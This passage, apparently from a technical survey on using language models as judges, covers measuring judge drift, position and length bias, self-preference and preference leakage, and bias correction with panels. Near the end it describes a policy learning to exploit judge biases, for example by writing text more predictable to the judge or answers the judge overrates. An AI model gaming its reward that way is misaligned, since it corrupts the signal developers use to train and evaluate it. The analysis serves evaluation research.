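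The method never attributed the effect of that switch to the product, but it could hardly have done so, because a more lenient judge raises scores and the other alarm responds only to falls. In a harder test, the judge was the same model with a stricter prompt that told it to choose the lower score when in doubt. The product also got worse in half of the 120 runs. With a window of 300 answers, the method attributed the change to the judge in 110 runs and to the product in 10. With a window of 50, it wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29. On the summaries, where the stricter prompt lowered scores more, it was right in all 120 runs with the wider window. When both have changed, attributing the change to the judge is only partly correct, and the developer has to measure the product again after dealing with the judge.

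The usual alternative is to run a significance test, the z-test, on recent scores each time a new one arrives. A single test at the 5% level has a one in 20 chance of a false alarm, but repeating the test makes at least one false alarm more likely. On streams where nothing had changed, repeated tests raised a false alarm 75% of the time on one data set and 67% on the other, the summaries. Li's method raised false alarms in 2 of 60 such streams on each data set.

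A developer who knows when the version changed can use a simpler test, which is to have the old and new versions score the same essays and compare the averages. When Sunkavalli did this, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five version changes. The smallest change, a shift of 19 points out of 1,000, required about 100 essays.

Both methods track averages, so they can miss a change like Gemma's, where weak proposals lost points and strong ones gained them, because the losses and gains can nearly cancel out. Li's anchors also combine all topics, which makes a change limited to medical questions, for example, harder to notice. Even when anchor scores stay steady, the judge's errors on a policy's new answers may be growing.

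### What it costs to keep a judge frozen

A developer who wants a judge that stays the same therefore has to run open weights, keep the prompt and settings with them, and preserve software that produces the same numbers. This rules out the strongest models that companies offer only as a service. It also means giving up improvements. A developer who had kept Gemma 3 for the sake of a consistent record would have missed out on a better judge in Gemma 4, whose rankings of the proposals had a correlation of 0.59 with the human reviewers' rankings, against 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges.

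Li warns that the anchor set's labels also stop being a valid reference if people's idea of a good answer changes. The remedy is to have people relabel the anchors from time to time, which lets in some human drift, but only on a few hundred items.

Freezing the judge has fewer drawbacks if the developer does it for one training run at a time. Between runs, the developer can audit a successor while the old judge is still available, rescore the saved answers with the new judge, and start a new series of scores. If another company hosts the judge, the developer has to do this before that company shuts it down.

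## Position bias in judges that are consistent

A frozen judge that always gives the same verdict on the same prompt may still change its verdict when the two answers in the prompt are swapped. This position bias arises only when a prompt contains several answers, so it affects preference labels and win rates but not scores for single answers, such as those in direct RLAIF.

### Two ways to measure it

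Suppose a developer compares two equally good models on 100 prompts. In 70 of the pairs, one answer is clearly better, and each model wins 35 of these. The other 30 pairs are close, and the judge always chooses the first answer. If the developer always puts model A's answer first, A wins 35 + 30 = 65 of the 100 comparisons. If the developer flips a coin to set the order for each pair, each model wins 50 on average.

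The *flip rate* is the share of pairs whose verdict changes when the answers swap places, which is 30% here. Another common measure is the distance between the first answer's win rate and one half, here 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15. If the judge never calls a tie, this distance can't exceed half the flip rate, but it can be much smaller. If a judge chose the first answer in both orders for 15 of the close pairs and the second answer in both orders for the other 15, the flip rate would still be 30%, but the distance would be zero. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) lists the same two ideas as conflict rate and preference fairness. For judges that give a score or a probability, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) measures how much the judgments differ between the two orders.

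Randomizing the order keeps position bias from favoring either side on average, but the judge's verdicts on the close pairs still carry no information about which answer is better. Suppose A's answers are really better in 20 of the 30 close pairs. An accurate judge would give A 55 wins, but this one still gives A 50 on average, because the order alone decides those pairs.

A fixed position bias can also shift the win rate by different amounts at different checkpoints. Suppose the developer always puts the policy's answer first and compares it with the same baseline model. At an early checkpoint the two models are equally good, so the policy wins 65%. A later checkpoint is better, and 90 pairs are clear and 10 are close. The policy wins 54 of the clear pairs and all 10 close ones, so its win rate is 64%. With random order, the win rate would have risen from 50% to 59%. The judge hasn't changed,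 but its bias hides the whole improvement because position decides fewer pairs at the later checkpoint.

### Why close pairs flip

Xu and colleagues model position bias as a constant κ added to the first answer's lead in quality when a judge compares two answers. If κ is 1, the first answer wins unless the second is better by more than 1 point. The order decides the verdict only when the answers are within 1 point, so the same judge looks more biased on a set with more close pairs.

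The first measurements of position bias were so large because the judges compared answers that were sometimes hard even for people to tell apart. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then asked judges to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46.2% and Claude-v1 for 23.8%. When the verdicts conflicted, all three mostly favoured the answer shown first.

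Some of Claude-v1's bias toward the first answer was a preference for a name. When the researchers renamed the assistants in the prompt, the share of pairs in which it favoured the first answer fell from 75.0% to 11.2%. It favoured the second in 28.7% of pairs after the change. The direction of the bias can also vary. The survey describes ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, as favouring the second position.

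In *Judging the Judges*, the largest early study, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected over 150,000 evaluations from 15 judges on 22 tasks. They repeated the comparisons to see how much the verdicts varied by chance, and found that chance couldn't explain the bias. The bias differed between judges and between tasks. It depended strongly on the gap in quality between the two answers, as the model above predicts, but only slightly on the length of the material in the prompt.

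Small judges can still be very sensitive to order. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judges on 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts in 25.3% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a 4B Qwen 3 model and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. Developers who need millions of cheap labels may choose judges of about this size.

### Twenty-one judges in 2026

The broadest recent evidence is in *Reliability without Validity*, by Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026). They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges at temperature 0 in March and April 2026. They measured position bias on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with human verdicts on pairs of answers. For 17 of the judges, they also measured flip rates on both MT-Bench and JudgeBench, whose harder pairs have an objectively correct answer. Test-retest reliability measures how well a judge agrees with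 itself when given the same prompts again, and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Position bias | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Test-retest, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.958 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.888 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 0.959 |
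| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.932 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.988 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.992 |

Newer and larger judges were generally less biased, with exceptions. GPT-5.4 was among the most biased, but the researchers had suppressed its reasoning, as they had for other judges that normally reason first, and it might do better if allowed to reason.

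A developer needs to measure both how often a judge's verdicts flip and whether the flips favour one position. Minimax M2.7 and Qwen 3 8B flipped about equally often, but Qwen's flips favoured one position, while Minimax's mostly cancelled out. Minimax also repeated its own verdicts less reliably, so some of its flips were noise.

The position-bias figures may be too high. Norman and colleagues define the measure as how far the first answer's win rate is from one half. Without ties, this distance shouldn't exceed half the flip rate, but the published figures for Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash are slightly higher than the whole flip rate. The published figures may be the difference between the first and second answers' win rates, which is twice the distance. Or ties may have counted against the first answer, which would make a judge that calls many ties look biased even if it favoured neither position.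 The flip rates don't have this problem.

Across the 17 judges, the average flip rate rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench. Whether a pair is close depends partly on the judge, because two answers to a hard problem look equally plausible to a judge that can't solve it. GPT-4o-mini chose the correct answer in 68% of the JudgeBench pairs and flipped on 38%, while Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 96% and flipped on 2%. If an improving policy starts to write answers that a frozen judge can't tell apart, the order in which they are presented will decide more of the verdicts.

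Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of identical answers and found position bias of at most 0.04, which he calls negligible. This is weak evidence about answers that are different but close in quality, because a judge can easily recognise identical answers and call a tie, as Zheng and colleagues found in 2023. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Soumik's five judges, flipped on 12% to 22% of pairs in Norman and colleagues' data.

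### Repeating a verdict doesn't test it

Two judges in the table, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had test-retest reliability above 0.95 and position bias above 0.10. A judge can have both because test-retest reliability measures only whether it repeats its verdicts, though Norman and colleagues call the combination a paradox. A judge that always chose the first answer would repeat every verdict, but its flip rate would be 100% when the answers were swapped. To reveal a constant error, the developer has to change its cause, in this case the order of the answers.

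High repeatability isn't a sign of bias, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the third most repeatable of the 17 judges, at 0.977, and flipped on only 3.5% of the MT-Bench pairs.

Checks for drift have the same limitation. A developer can see whether a judge has changed by having it compare the same anchor pairs each month, always in the same order. But a frozen judge passes that check however biased it is, so the developer should also present the pairs in both orders.

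### When 85% agreement means 0.48

Agreement with people can also hide position bias. On MT-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the human verdict 85.1% of the time. Norman and colleagues also report Cohen's κ (unrelated to the κ above), which subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Sonnet's κ was only 0.484, and the gap between the two figures was at least 33 percentage points for every judge.

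Most of the gap between the 85% agreement and κ probably comes from ties, because the 85% leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while κ seems to include them. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement of about one third, since a verdict can be A, B or a tie. Correcting for that would only reduce 85% to (0.85 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 0.78.

In Zheng and colleagues' older figures, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of pairs when ties were excluded and 66% when they were included. The experts agreed with one another on 81% and 63%. With chance agreement of one third, the figures that include ties give a κ of about 0.49 between GPT-4 and the experts and about 0.45 among the experts. A κ near 0.48 on MT-Bench is therefore roughly what two people achieve, so it doesn't show that the judge is poor. The 85% is misleading because it leaves out the pairs that people found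 closest, where order is most likely to decide the verdict.

### Length bias depends on the test

Norman and colleagues also measured length bias, as the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They suggest that length bias has become a much smaller problem since 2023, but warn that they used only one prompt and one measure.

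Soumik's more direct test contradicts this for some of the same judges. He had a model expand 50 answers to almost three times their length without adding new facts. Llama 3.3 70B chose the longer version 44 percentage points more often than the shorter one, although its correlation in the other study was 0.001. Gemini 2.5 Pro favored the longer version by 40 points, GPT-4o had almost no preference, and Claude Sonnet 4 favored the shorter version by 12 points. A correlation near zero across ordinary answers therefore doesn't show that a judge would ignore padding.

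### Judging both orders

The easiest remedy for position bias is to randomize the order of the answers. The policy can control the length of its answer but not where it appears, so position then adds noise to the labels without giving the policy anything to exploit.

The usual alternative is to run the judge twice, once in each order, and call a tie if the verdicts conflict. In the example with 100 pairs, the 70 clear pairs would keep their verdicts and the 30 close ones would become ties. This shows the developer which verdicts depended on the order, but it requires twice as many calls.

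For estimating a win rate, those calls are usually better used on new pairs. With 200 calls, the developer could judge 100 pairs in both orders, counting ties as half a win, for a standard error of about 4.2 percentage points. Judging 200 different pairs once each, in random order, would reduce it to about 3.5. If new answers cost little, judging both orders is more precise only when more than half the verdicts flip. Judging both orders is more useful for training labels, where the developer wants to know which individual labels to trust.

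Averaging the judge's probabilities across the two orders preserves information that is lost when conflicting verdicts are recorded as ties. Suppose answer A is better by 0.4 points and κ is 1. The judge prefers A with probability 0.80 when A comes first (σ(0.4 + 1)) and 0.35 when it comes second (σ(0.4 − 1)). If the developer keeps only the likelier verdict in each order, the two conflict and the pair becomes a tie. The average is 0.58, close to the 0.60 that a judge without position bias would give. Lee, Phatale and colleagues averaged this way for their AI-feedback labels. The method needs access to the judge's probabilities, which many companies don't provide for hosted models.

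Soumik tested the version with ties on MT-Bench and on LLMBar, where one answer is always better. The table gives agreement with the human labels.

| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, both orders | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
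| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |

Only Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain on MT-Bench was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons. On LLMBar, agreement fell for every judge, and Soumik concludes that swapping discards correct verdicts on clear-cut cases.

That overstates the loss. When a verdict flips after the answers are swapped, the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other, so judging in a single order gets about half of these pairs right by luck. Soumik counts every tie on LLMBar as an error, so the judge no longer gets credit for that half. GPT-4o's score fell by 11 points, about what one would expect if 22% of its verdicts flipped. It would hardly have changed if he had counted each tie as half right.

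A better prompt can reduce the number of conflicts. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged the MT-Bench pairs in both orders with a plain prompt, 32.8% ended in ties. When Soumik also asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on a rubric, the share of ties fell to 12.5%, and agreement with people rose to 69.5%. The same change lowered Llama's agreement on LLMBar to 53.5%, so the benefit isn't general. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* even found fewer cases of extreme position bias when judges compared pairs without writing out their reasoning.

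Developers can also have the judge score each answer separately and then compare the scores. In Zheng and colleagues' study, GPT-4 agreed with people equally often with either method when ties were excluded. When ties were included, it agreed with people 60% of the time with separate scoring and 66% with direct comparison, partly because separate scoring produced more ties.

### When debiasing hides real differences

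Ties are correct when two answers are equally good, but a remedy can also produce them when one answer is better. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) studied this in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* with a different bias, a preference for answers that display citations. When two answers had the same content but only one displayed its sources, GPT-5.5 chose the one with sources 85.8% of the time. Instructions to ignore citation formatting reduced that rate to zero.

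The researchers then tested pairs in which both answers reached the right conclusion, but the one with citations left out a step in the supporting argument. Two people independently preferred the complete answer in 91 of 100 pairs. With a plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer every time. When told to judge correctness first and use the completeness of the support only to break ties, it chose the complete answer in 71.5% of pairs and called a tie in the other 28.5%. DeepSeek V4-Flash called a tie in 21%. With a stricter prompt, the three commercial judges chose the complete answer in only 2% to 15% of pairs, but that prompt told them to call a tie whenever both conclusions were correct.

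The judges still recognised plainly wrong answers at least 93% of the time, so a test using only obvious errors would have missed the problem. Zhao and colleagues largely solved it by having the judge restate both answers in a standard form without citations and then compare the restated versions. This recovered at least 96.5% of the correct choices but cost five to six times as much as a single call.

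Their experiment changed the instructions, so it doesn't measure the downside of swapping the order. But calling a tie whenever the two orders conflict carries a similar risk, because small real differences are the most likely to produce conflicting verdicts. A tied pair gives a policy no preference to learn from. A developer can check for this by including pairs with a modest, human-confirmed difference in the anchor set and counting how many become ties.

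## Self-preference and how much of it is real

A developer can measure position bias by swapping the order of two answers, but can't swap who wrote them. A judge may prefer its own answer because the judge wrote it or because the answer is better. Strong models tend to write good answers, so even a fair judge would often choose its own. Self-preference is only the part of this preference that the quality of the answers doesn't explain.

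### Separating bias from quality

Suppose a judge and a group of people score the same answers out of 10:

| | Judge's own answers | Another model's answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's average score | 8.0 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| People's average score | 7.5 | 7.0 | 0.5 |
| Judge minus people | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The judge's raw gap has two parts:

raw gap = difference in quality + self-preference

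If people's scores measure quality correctly, the judge's answers really are better by 0.5, and the remaining 0.3 of the gap in the judge's scores is self-preference. The judge also scores the other model's answers 0.2 higher than people do, which is general leniency. A developer who looked only at the judge's own answers would see that the judge scores them 0.5 higher than people do, and would mistake the 0.2 of leniency for self-preference.

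*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of reference in its DBG score, which is the judge's score for its own answers minus a "gold" score for the same answers. The gold judgments came from a majority vote of three other models. When the scores are win rates, leniency doesn't distort the result because it cancels out within each pair. If a judge chooses its own answer in 60% of pairs and the gold panel chooses the judge's answer in 52%, the bias is 8 percentage points.

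### Recognition or predictability

Early work had no such reference. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) had three models summarise news articles, then asked each model which summaries were better and which it had written. When a judge scored summaries separately, the paper measured preference by comparing each score with the one the judge gave its own summary. If GPT-4 gave its own summary 3 and Claude 2's summary 2, Claude 2's share of the total was 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4, and a share below 0.5 meant that GPT-4 preferred its own.

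All three models favoured their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a human, and they also found human summaries the easiest to tell apart from their own. When Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned models to be better or worse at recognising their own summaries, self-preference rose or fell with recognition. They took this as a sign that recognition causes self-preference. For some models and data sets, swapping the labels that named each summary's source also reversed the preference.

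Later researchers questioned the measurement because it didn't account for quality. A model may prefer its own summary to a human-written one because its summary is better.

Judges may also favour their own answers without recognising them. A language model assigns a probability to every word it reads, and its own text is easy for it to predict because it generates words to which it assigns high probability. If judges give higher marks to predictable text, they will favour their own answers and those of similar models.

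### How four model families rated one another

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on four families of open models from 2024. Judges from each family compared answers from all the families to 194 prompts, in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total. No judge evaluated its own answers, so the study measures preference for other models in the judge's family.

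The obvious approach is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. Support here means the share of comparisons won, with ties counted as half. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% and the other families an average of 46.0%, an apparent bias of 16 points. But the other judges liked Qwen's answers too. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared how different judges rated the same family's answers:

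| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other three | Difference in points | Apparent bias by the obvious method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | About 6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 (before rounding) | About 6 |

Qwen and Yi are equally biased toward their own answers. The obvious way to measure this bias overstated Qwen's because Qwen wrote the best answers, and hid Yi's because Yi wrote the worst.

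The average difference was 6.7 points. For scale, the median gap between neighbouring models in the top ten on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 1.09 points, though the two figures measure different things. The 6.7 points may be too low, because these judges often changed their verdict when the order of the answers changed, and the researchers counted those pairs as ties. On pairs with consistent verdicts the difference was 21.1 points, but those pairs aren't a fair sample.

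The preference was closely linked to predictability. Judges gave each token (a word or part of a word) a typical probability of about 0.50 in answers from their own model family, compared with 0.25 in answers from other families. After controlling for quality, length and style, Awuni and colleagues found that being from the same family as the judge raised an answer's log odds of support by 0.299, enough to raise a 50% chance to 57%. When they also controlled for predictability, the increase fell to 0.116, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 53%.

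That is a drop of 61%, but it doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, because judges may value qualities such as clarity that also make text easier to predict. The researchers suggest testing this directly by varying predictability while holding quality fixed.

### A statistical model with human scores

Spiliopoulou and colleagues at Amazon Web Services used people as the reference. In *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), nine models answered 596 prompts and then scored all the answers, and three trained people rated each answer on up to six qualities. The researchers fitted a regression that, in simplified form, is

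judge's score = leniency + β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote the answer) + λ (if a relative did)

Here β measures how closely the judge's scores follow people's scores, γ is self-preference and λ is preference for related models. In the paper's example, leniency is zero, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. An answer that people score at 0.5 then gets 0.4 from the judge if an unrelated model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it.

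GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low, mainly on faithfulness to the source text. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't. Many of the effects were only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but most models' average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.00, where a difference of 0.02 can change their ranking.

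Because the human ratings are noisy, the regression may remove only part of the real difference in quality and count the rest as self-preference. Agreement among the three raters, adjusted for chance, was only 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although all three gave the same score 81% of the time. The researchers got similar results when they replaced the human scores with those of unrelated AI judges, which makes it less likely that noise explains all of the measured self-preference.

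### A measure without human labels

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the reference because human ratings are expensive. The two models scored 2,000 answers from 20 other models for $77.81, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human scores. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points out of 10.

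Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders. Yang and colleagues measured self-preference as how often a model chose its own answer both times, minus how often it chose a particular answer both times when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat, for example, chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4% for other models' answers, so its self-preference was 30.7 points.

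Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three had a self-preference near zero. DeepSeek-V3.2 favoured its own answers by 22.6 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavoured its own by 22.9. *Play Favorites* had found that an earlier version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, favoured its own answers. The methods differ, but a developer shouldn't assume that a new version of a judge has the same bias as the old one.

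Subtracting the baseline as Yang and colleagues define it can't remove general preferences for style or length, though they say it does. Each pair of other models' answers enters the baseline twice, once with each answer as the designated choice. If the judge is consistent, exactly one of the two counts as a success, whatever style it prefers. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, and a judge that both writes and prefers long answers will still appear to favour itself.

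Errors in the reference also affect the results. If GPT-5 and Gemini overrate Claude's answers, Claude's "equally good" answers are really worse, and Claude will seem biased against itself when it rejects them. Three experts agreed with the method on whether two answers were equally good in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases, so the reference is reasonable but far from exact. The breakdown by task also conflicts with the overall results, since the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B has an overall bias of 12.4 points but a bias of over 33 points on each of the three task types that make up 86% of the prompts. For the most extreme models, the direction of the bias is probably more reliable than its exact size.

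### Voting for one's own wrong answer

Questions with known answers make it possible to check a judge's preferences without relying on people or other judges. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used such questions to separate justified preference from harmful preference, where a judge chooses its own wrong answer over a correct one. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, but largely because those answers were correct. Harmful preference persisted mainly on questions the judge was bad at answering.

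*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) points out a flaw in this measure. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which solution is right. If it guesses, it will choose its own wrong answer about half the time. It would then score 50% for harmful self-preference, even if authorship had no effect on its choices.

Their solution is a control group. They take a question that the judge got wrong and replace its answer with another model's wrong answer, keeping the same correct answer as the alternative. The judge's self-preference is then

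how often it votes for its own wrong answer − how often it votes for other models' wrong answers

A judge that guesses scores 50% − 50% = 0. For tasks without a known answer, other models' verdicts determined which answers were worse.

They applied this control to four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery and by Chen, with 37,448 queries in total. The table shows a few of the results. The second column of percentages can be calculated from the other two.

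| Judge and task | Votes for own worse answer | Votes for others' worse answers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple-choice questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, translation | 31.0% | 27.9% | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 30.6% | 35.7% | −5.1 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

Only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. On average, the judge's uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, leaving 10.4% above the control. The conference page for *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* describes the 89.6% differently. Its abstract seems to give it as the share covered by the findings that survived, and its lay summary gives it as the share of reported cases without true self-preference. The individual results fit the full paper's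 version, which attributes the 89.6% to uncertainty.

That figure mostly reflects a flaw in the old measure, which counted every vote for a judge's own wrong answer as bias, even when the judge was guessing. The remaining bias may still be large. A judge that chooses its own wrong answer 20 percentage points more often than someone else's is seriously biased. The average also hides large differences between judges, some of whose measured self-preference fell below zero, a reduction of more than 100%.

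The remaining bias was strongest in larger models. On multiple-choice questions, seven of 11 judges still favoured their own wrong answers significantly, compared with two of 11 in mathematics. All three judges tested on translation and truthfulness did too, by 3 to 12 points. Large judges make few mistakes, though, so some of these estimates rest on little data. For example, the mathematics result for Qwen 2.5 72B comes from about 20 questions per comparison.

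The summarisation result from Panickssery's study reversed. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose other models' inferior summaries about 18 to 23 percentage points more often than their own. This doesn't prove a bias against their own work, because the researchers matched summaries only by whether they lost to the same alternative. GPT-4's substitutes came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and may have been better than GPT-4's summaries even though they also lost.

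A judge may also favour its own wrong answer because it still judges that answer correct, in which case it should favour any solution with the same error. To check this, Roytburg and colleagues compared the judge's answer only with others that made the same error. Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own version by 13 points, Qwen 2.5 32B by 12 and Qwen 2.5 72B by 8, averaged over mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Shared errors therefore don't explain all of the preference in these three judges, but the other eight showed no positive bias in this test.

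Having the judge reason before its verdict, which the 2025 study had recommended, gave mixed results. Qwen 2.5 7B's bias rose from 9 to 19 points in mathematics and fell from 10 to −5 on multiple-choice questions.

The votes that Roytburg and colleagues attribute to uncertainty are still errors, and they still matter to a developer who trains on the judge's verdicts. If a judge approves wrong answers regardless of who wrote them, training on its verdicts reinforces those answers. Whether the errors come from self-preference or uncertainty matters for choosing a remedy, because using an unrelated judge removes self-preference but doesn't help if the new judge can't solve the problems either.

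### When the policy descends from the judge

A judge can also favour a policy that learned from it. Awuni and colleagues describe *preference leakage*, which Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) identified. It arises when the judge and the source of a model's training data overlap. If a developer fine-tunes a policy on answers written by the judge or a related model, the policy picks up some of the judge's style, and the judge may then reward that resemblance.

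Suppose a policy and an unrelated baseline are equally good, and the judge gives each 50% of the wins. The developer then fine-tunes the policy on the judge's answers, which changes its style but doesn't improve it. If the judge now favours the policy by the 6.7 points that Awuni and colleagues measured between families, its win rate rises to 56.7%. The judge hasn't changed, and the anchor set won't show a problem because none of its answers come from the new policy. (The 6.7 points only suggest a plausible size, since their study didn't test leakage.)

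In many training methods, the judge is related to the policy it rates. In Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding method they are the same model, and in EvoLM they are different sizes of Qwen3. If all checkpoints resemble the judge equally, its bias toward them is a constant offset that cancels when the developer compares them with each other. The bias remains in comparisons with unrelated models, or if the policy becomes more like the judge over time.

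During training, the same policy writes all the answers to a question, so a bonus for authorship would also cancel out among them. A bonus for predictable text would still affect their relative scores, because some answers are more predictable than others. The policy could then earn reward by writing text that is more predictable to the judge, and further training could strengthen this tendency.

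### Judges from other families

The simplest remedy is to use a judge from a different model family. This removes the direct relationship between the judge and the model it rates, but not every similarity. Awuni and colleagues cite evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, even outside their own family. Models from different companies may also have been trained on the same synthetic data, and outsiders often can't check whether they were.

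A panel of judges dilutes the bias of any one member. If one of four judges favours a candidate by 6.7 points and the others are neutral, the panel favours it by about 1.7. Including one judge from each candidate's model family helps further, but the biases cancel completely only if they are equally strong. If the Gemma judge favours Gemma by 8.4 points and the Llama judge favours Llama by 3.4, a four-judge panel would still favour Gemma over Llama by about 1.3 points.

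Awuni and colleagues found that when one judge came from the same family as one of the candidates, the panel's verdict differed from that of the balanced four-family panel on 18.5% of pairs. Not all of that difference is family preference, since changing the panel's members would alter some close verdicts anyway.

More judges also help less than their number suggests if they make the same mistakes. If the errors of n judges all have correlation ρ with one another, averaging them reduces noise only as much as this many independent judges would:

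n / ( 1 + (n − 1)·ρ )

For nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, the result is about two.

### Moving judges toward a consensus

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, try to correct each judge without human labels. They start from the Elo system used in chess, where a judge's rating of a model changes after every comparison by

K × ( result − expected result )

If two models have equal ratings, the expected result is 0.5, and with K = 32 the winner gains 16 points. UDA replaces K and the result with values from a small neural network. For a suspicious verdict, it might set K to 10 and count the win as 0.7, so the winner would gain only 2 points. One sign the network can use is how closely each answer resembles the judge's own answer to the same prompt. The researchers trained the network to move each judge's ratings closer to the average across all judges.

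They tested UDA with ten models that judged one another. Before the correction, judges' ratings of themselves ranged from 21% below to 56% above the average from the other judges. Afterwards, the range was 15% below to 4% above. On 100 new prompts, the judges' average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. This is good evidence that the correction brought these judges' rankings closer to human ones, though with only ten models to rank, a few changes in position can shift a correlation a lot.

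A simplified version of their argument shows why this correction reduces the judges' individual errors but not the error they share. Suppose three judges' scores for a model are off by +6, −2 and −1 points. If each judge moves halfway to the average, the errors become +3.5, −0.5 and 0. Their total size, ignoring sign, falls from 9 to 4, but their average stays at 1. If all three judges had overrated the model by 3 points, the correction would have changed nothing.

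Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges prefer long answers, UDA may pull a judge without that preference toward the others. They also warn that the best judges may become slightly less accurate.

AI judges share some biases. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), AI judges' ratings of a model's wordiness correlated at 0.87 with the length of its answers, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. Adding more judges of this kind would reduce the random error in the panel's average rating but not the shared bias.

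AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* reports that a research group at the National University of Singapore found 14 judges too willing to accept outputs as valid. Majority voting doesn't solve this, so the group rejected an output if at least four judges objected, which reduced the largest error to 2.8%. The rule works because the group already knew that the judges erred towards accepting outputs. A correction based on human labels for five models reduced the largest error to 1.2%, but took about 200 hours of human work.

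A developer with human labels should estimate the judge's error separately for models in its own family and for other models, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend. In the first example, the judge scored its own answers 0.5 too high and another model's 0.2 too high. Subtracting the average error of 0.35 from both would leave the judge's scores for its own answers 0.15 too high and its scores for the other model's 0.15 too low, so the self-preference of 0.3 would remain.

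## What training does to a fixed error

So far, the judges have mostly rated answers from models that weren't training on their scores. A policy that does train on them writes more of whatever the judge rates highly, including answers the judge overrates. The judge's average error then grows, even though its error on any particular answer stays the same.

Suppose that at the start of training, 30% of a policy's answers are good, 69% are ordinary and 1% are hollow. Good answers deserve a 7 and ordinary ones a 6, and the judge scores both correctly. Hollow answers sound impressive but deserve only a 5, and the judge gives them an 8. Because they are so rare, the judge's average score is only 0.03 too high.

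An idealised form of reinforcement learning multiplies each answer's probability by e^(λ × score), where λ is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

| λ | Hollow answers | Average true quality | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
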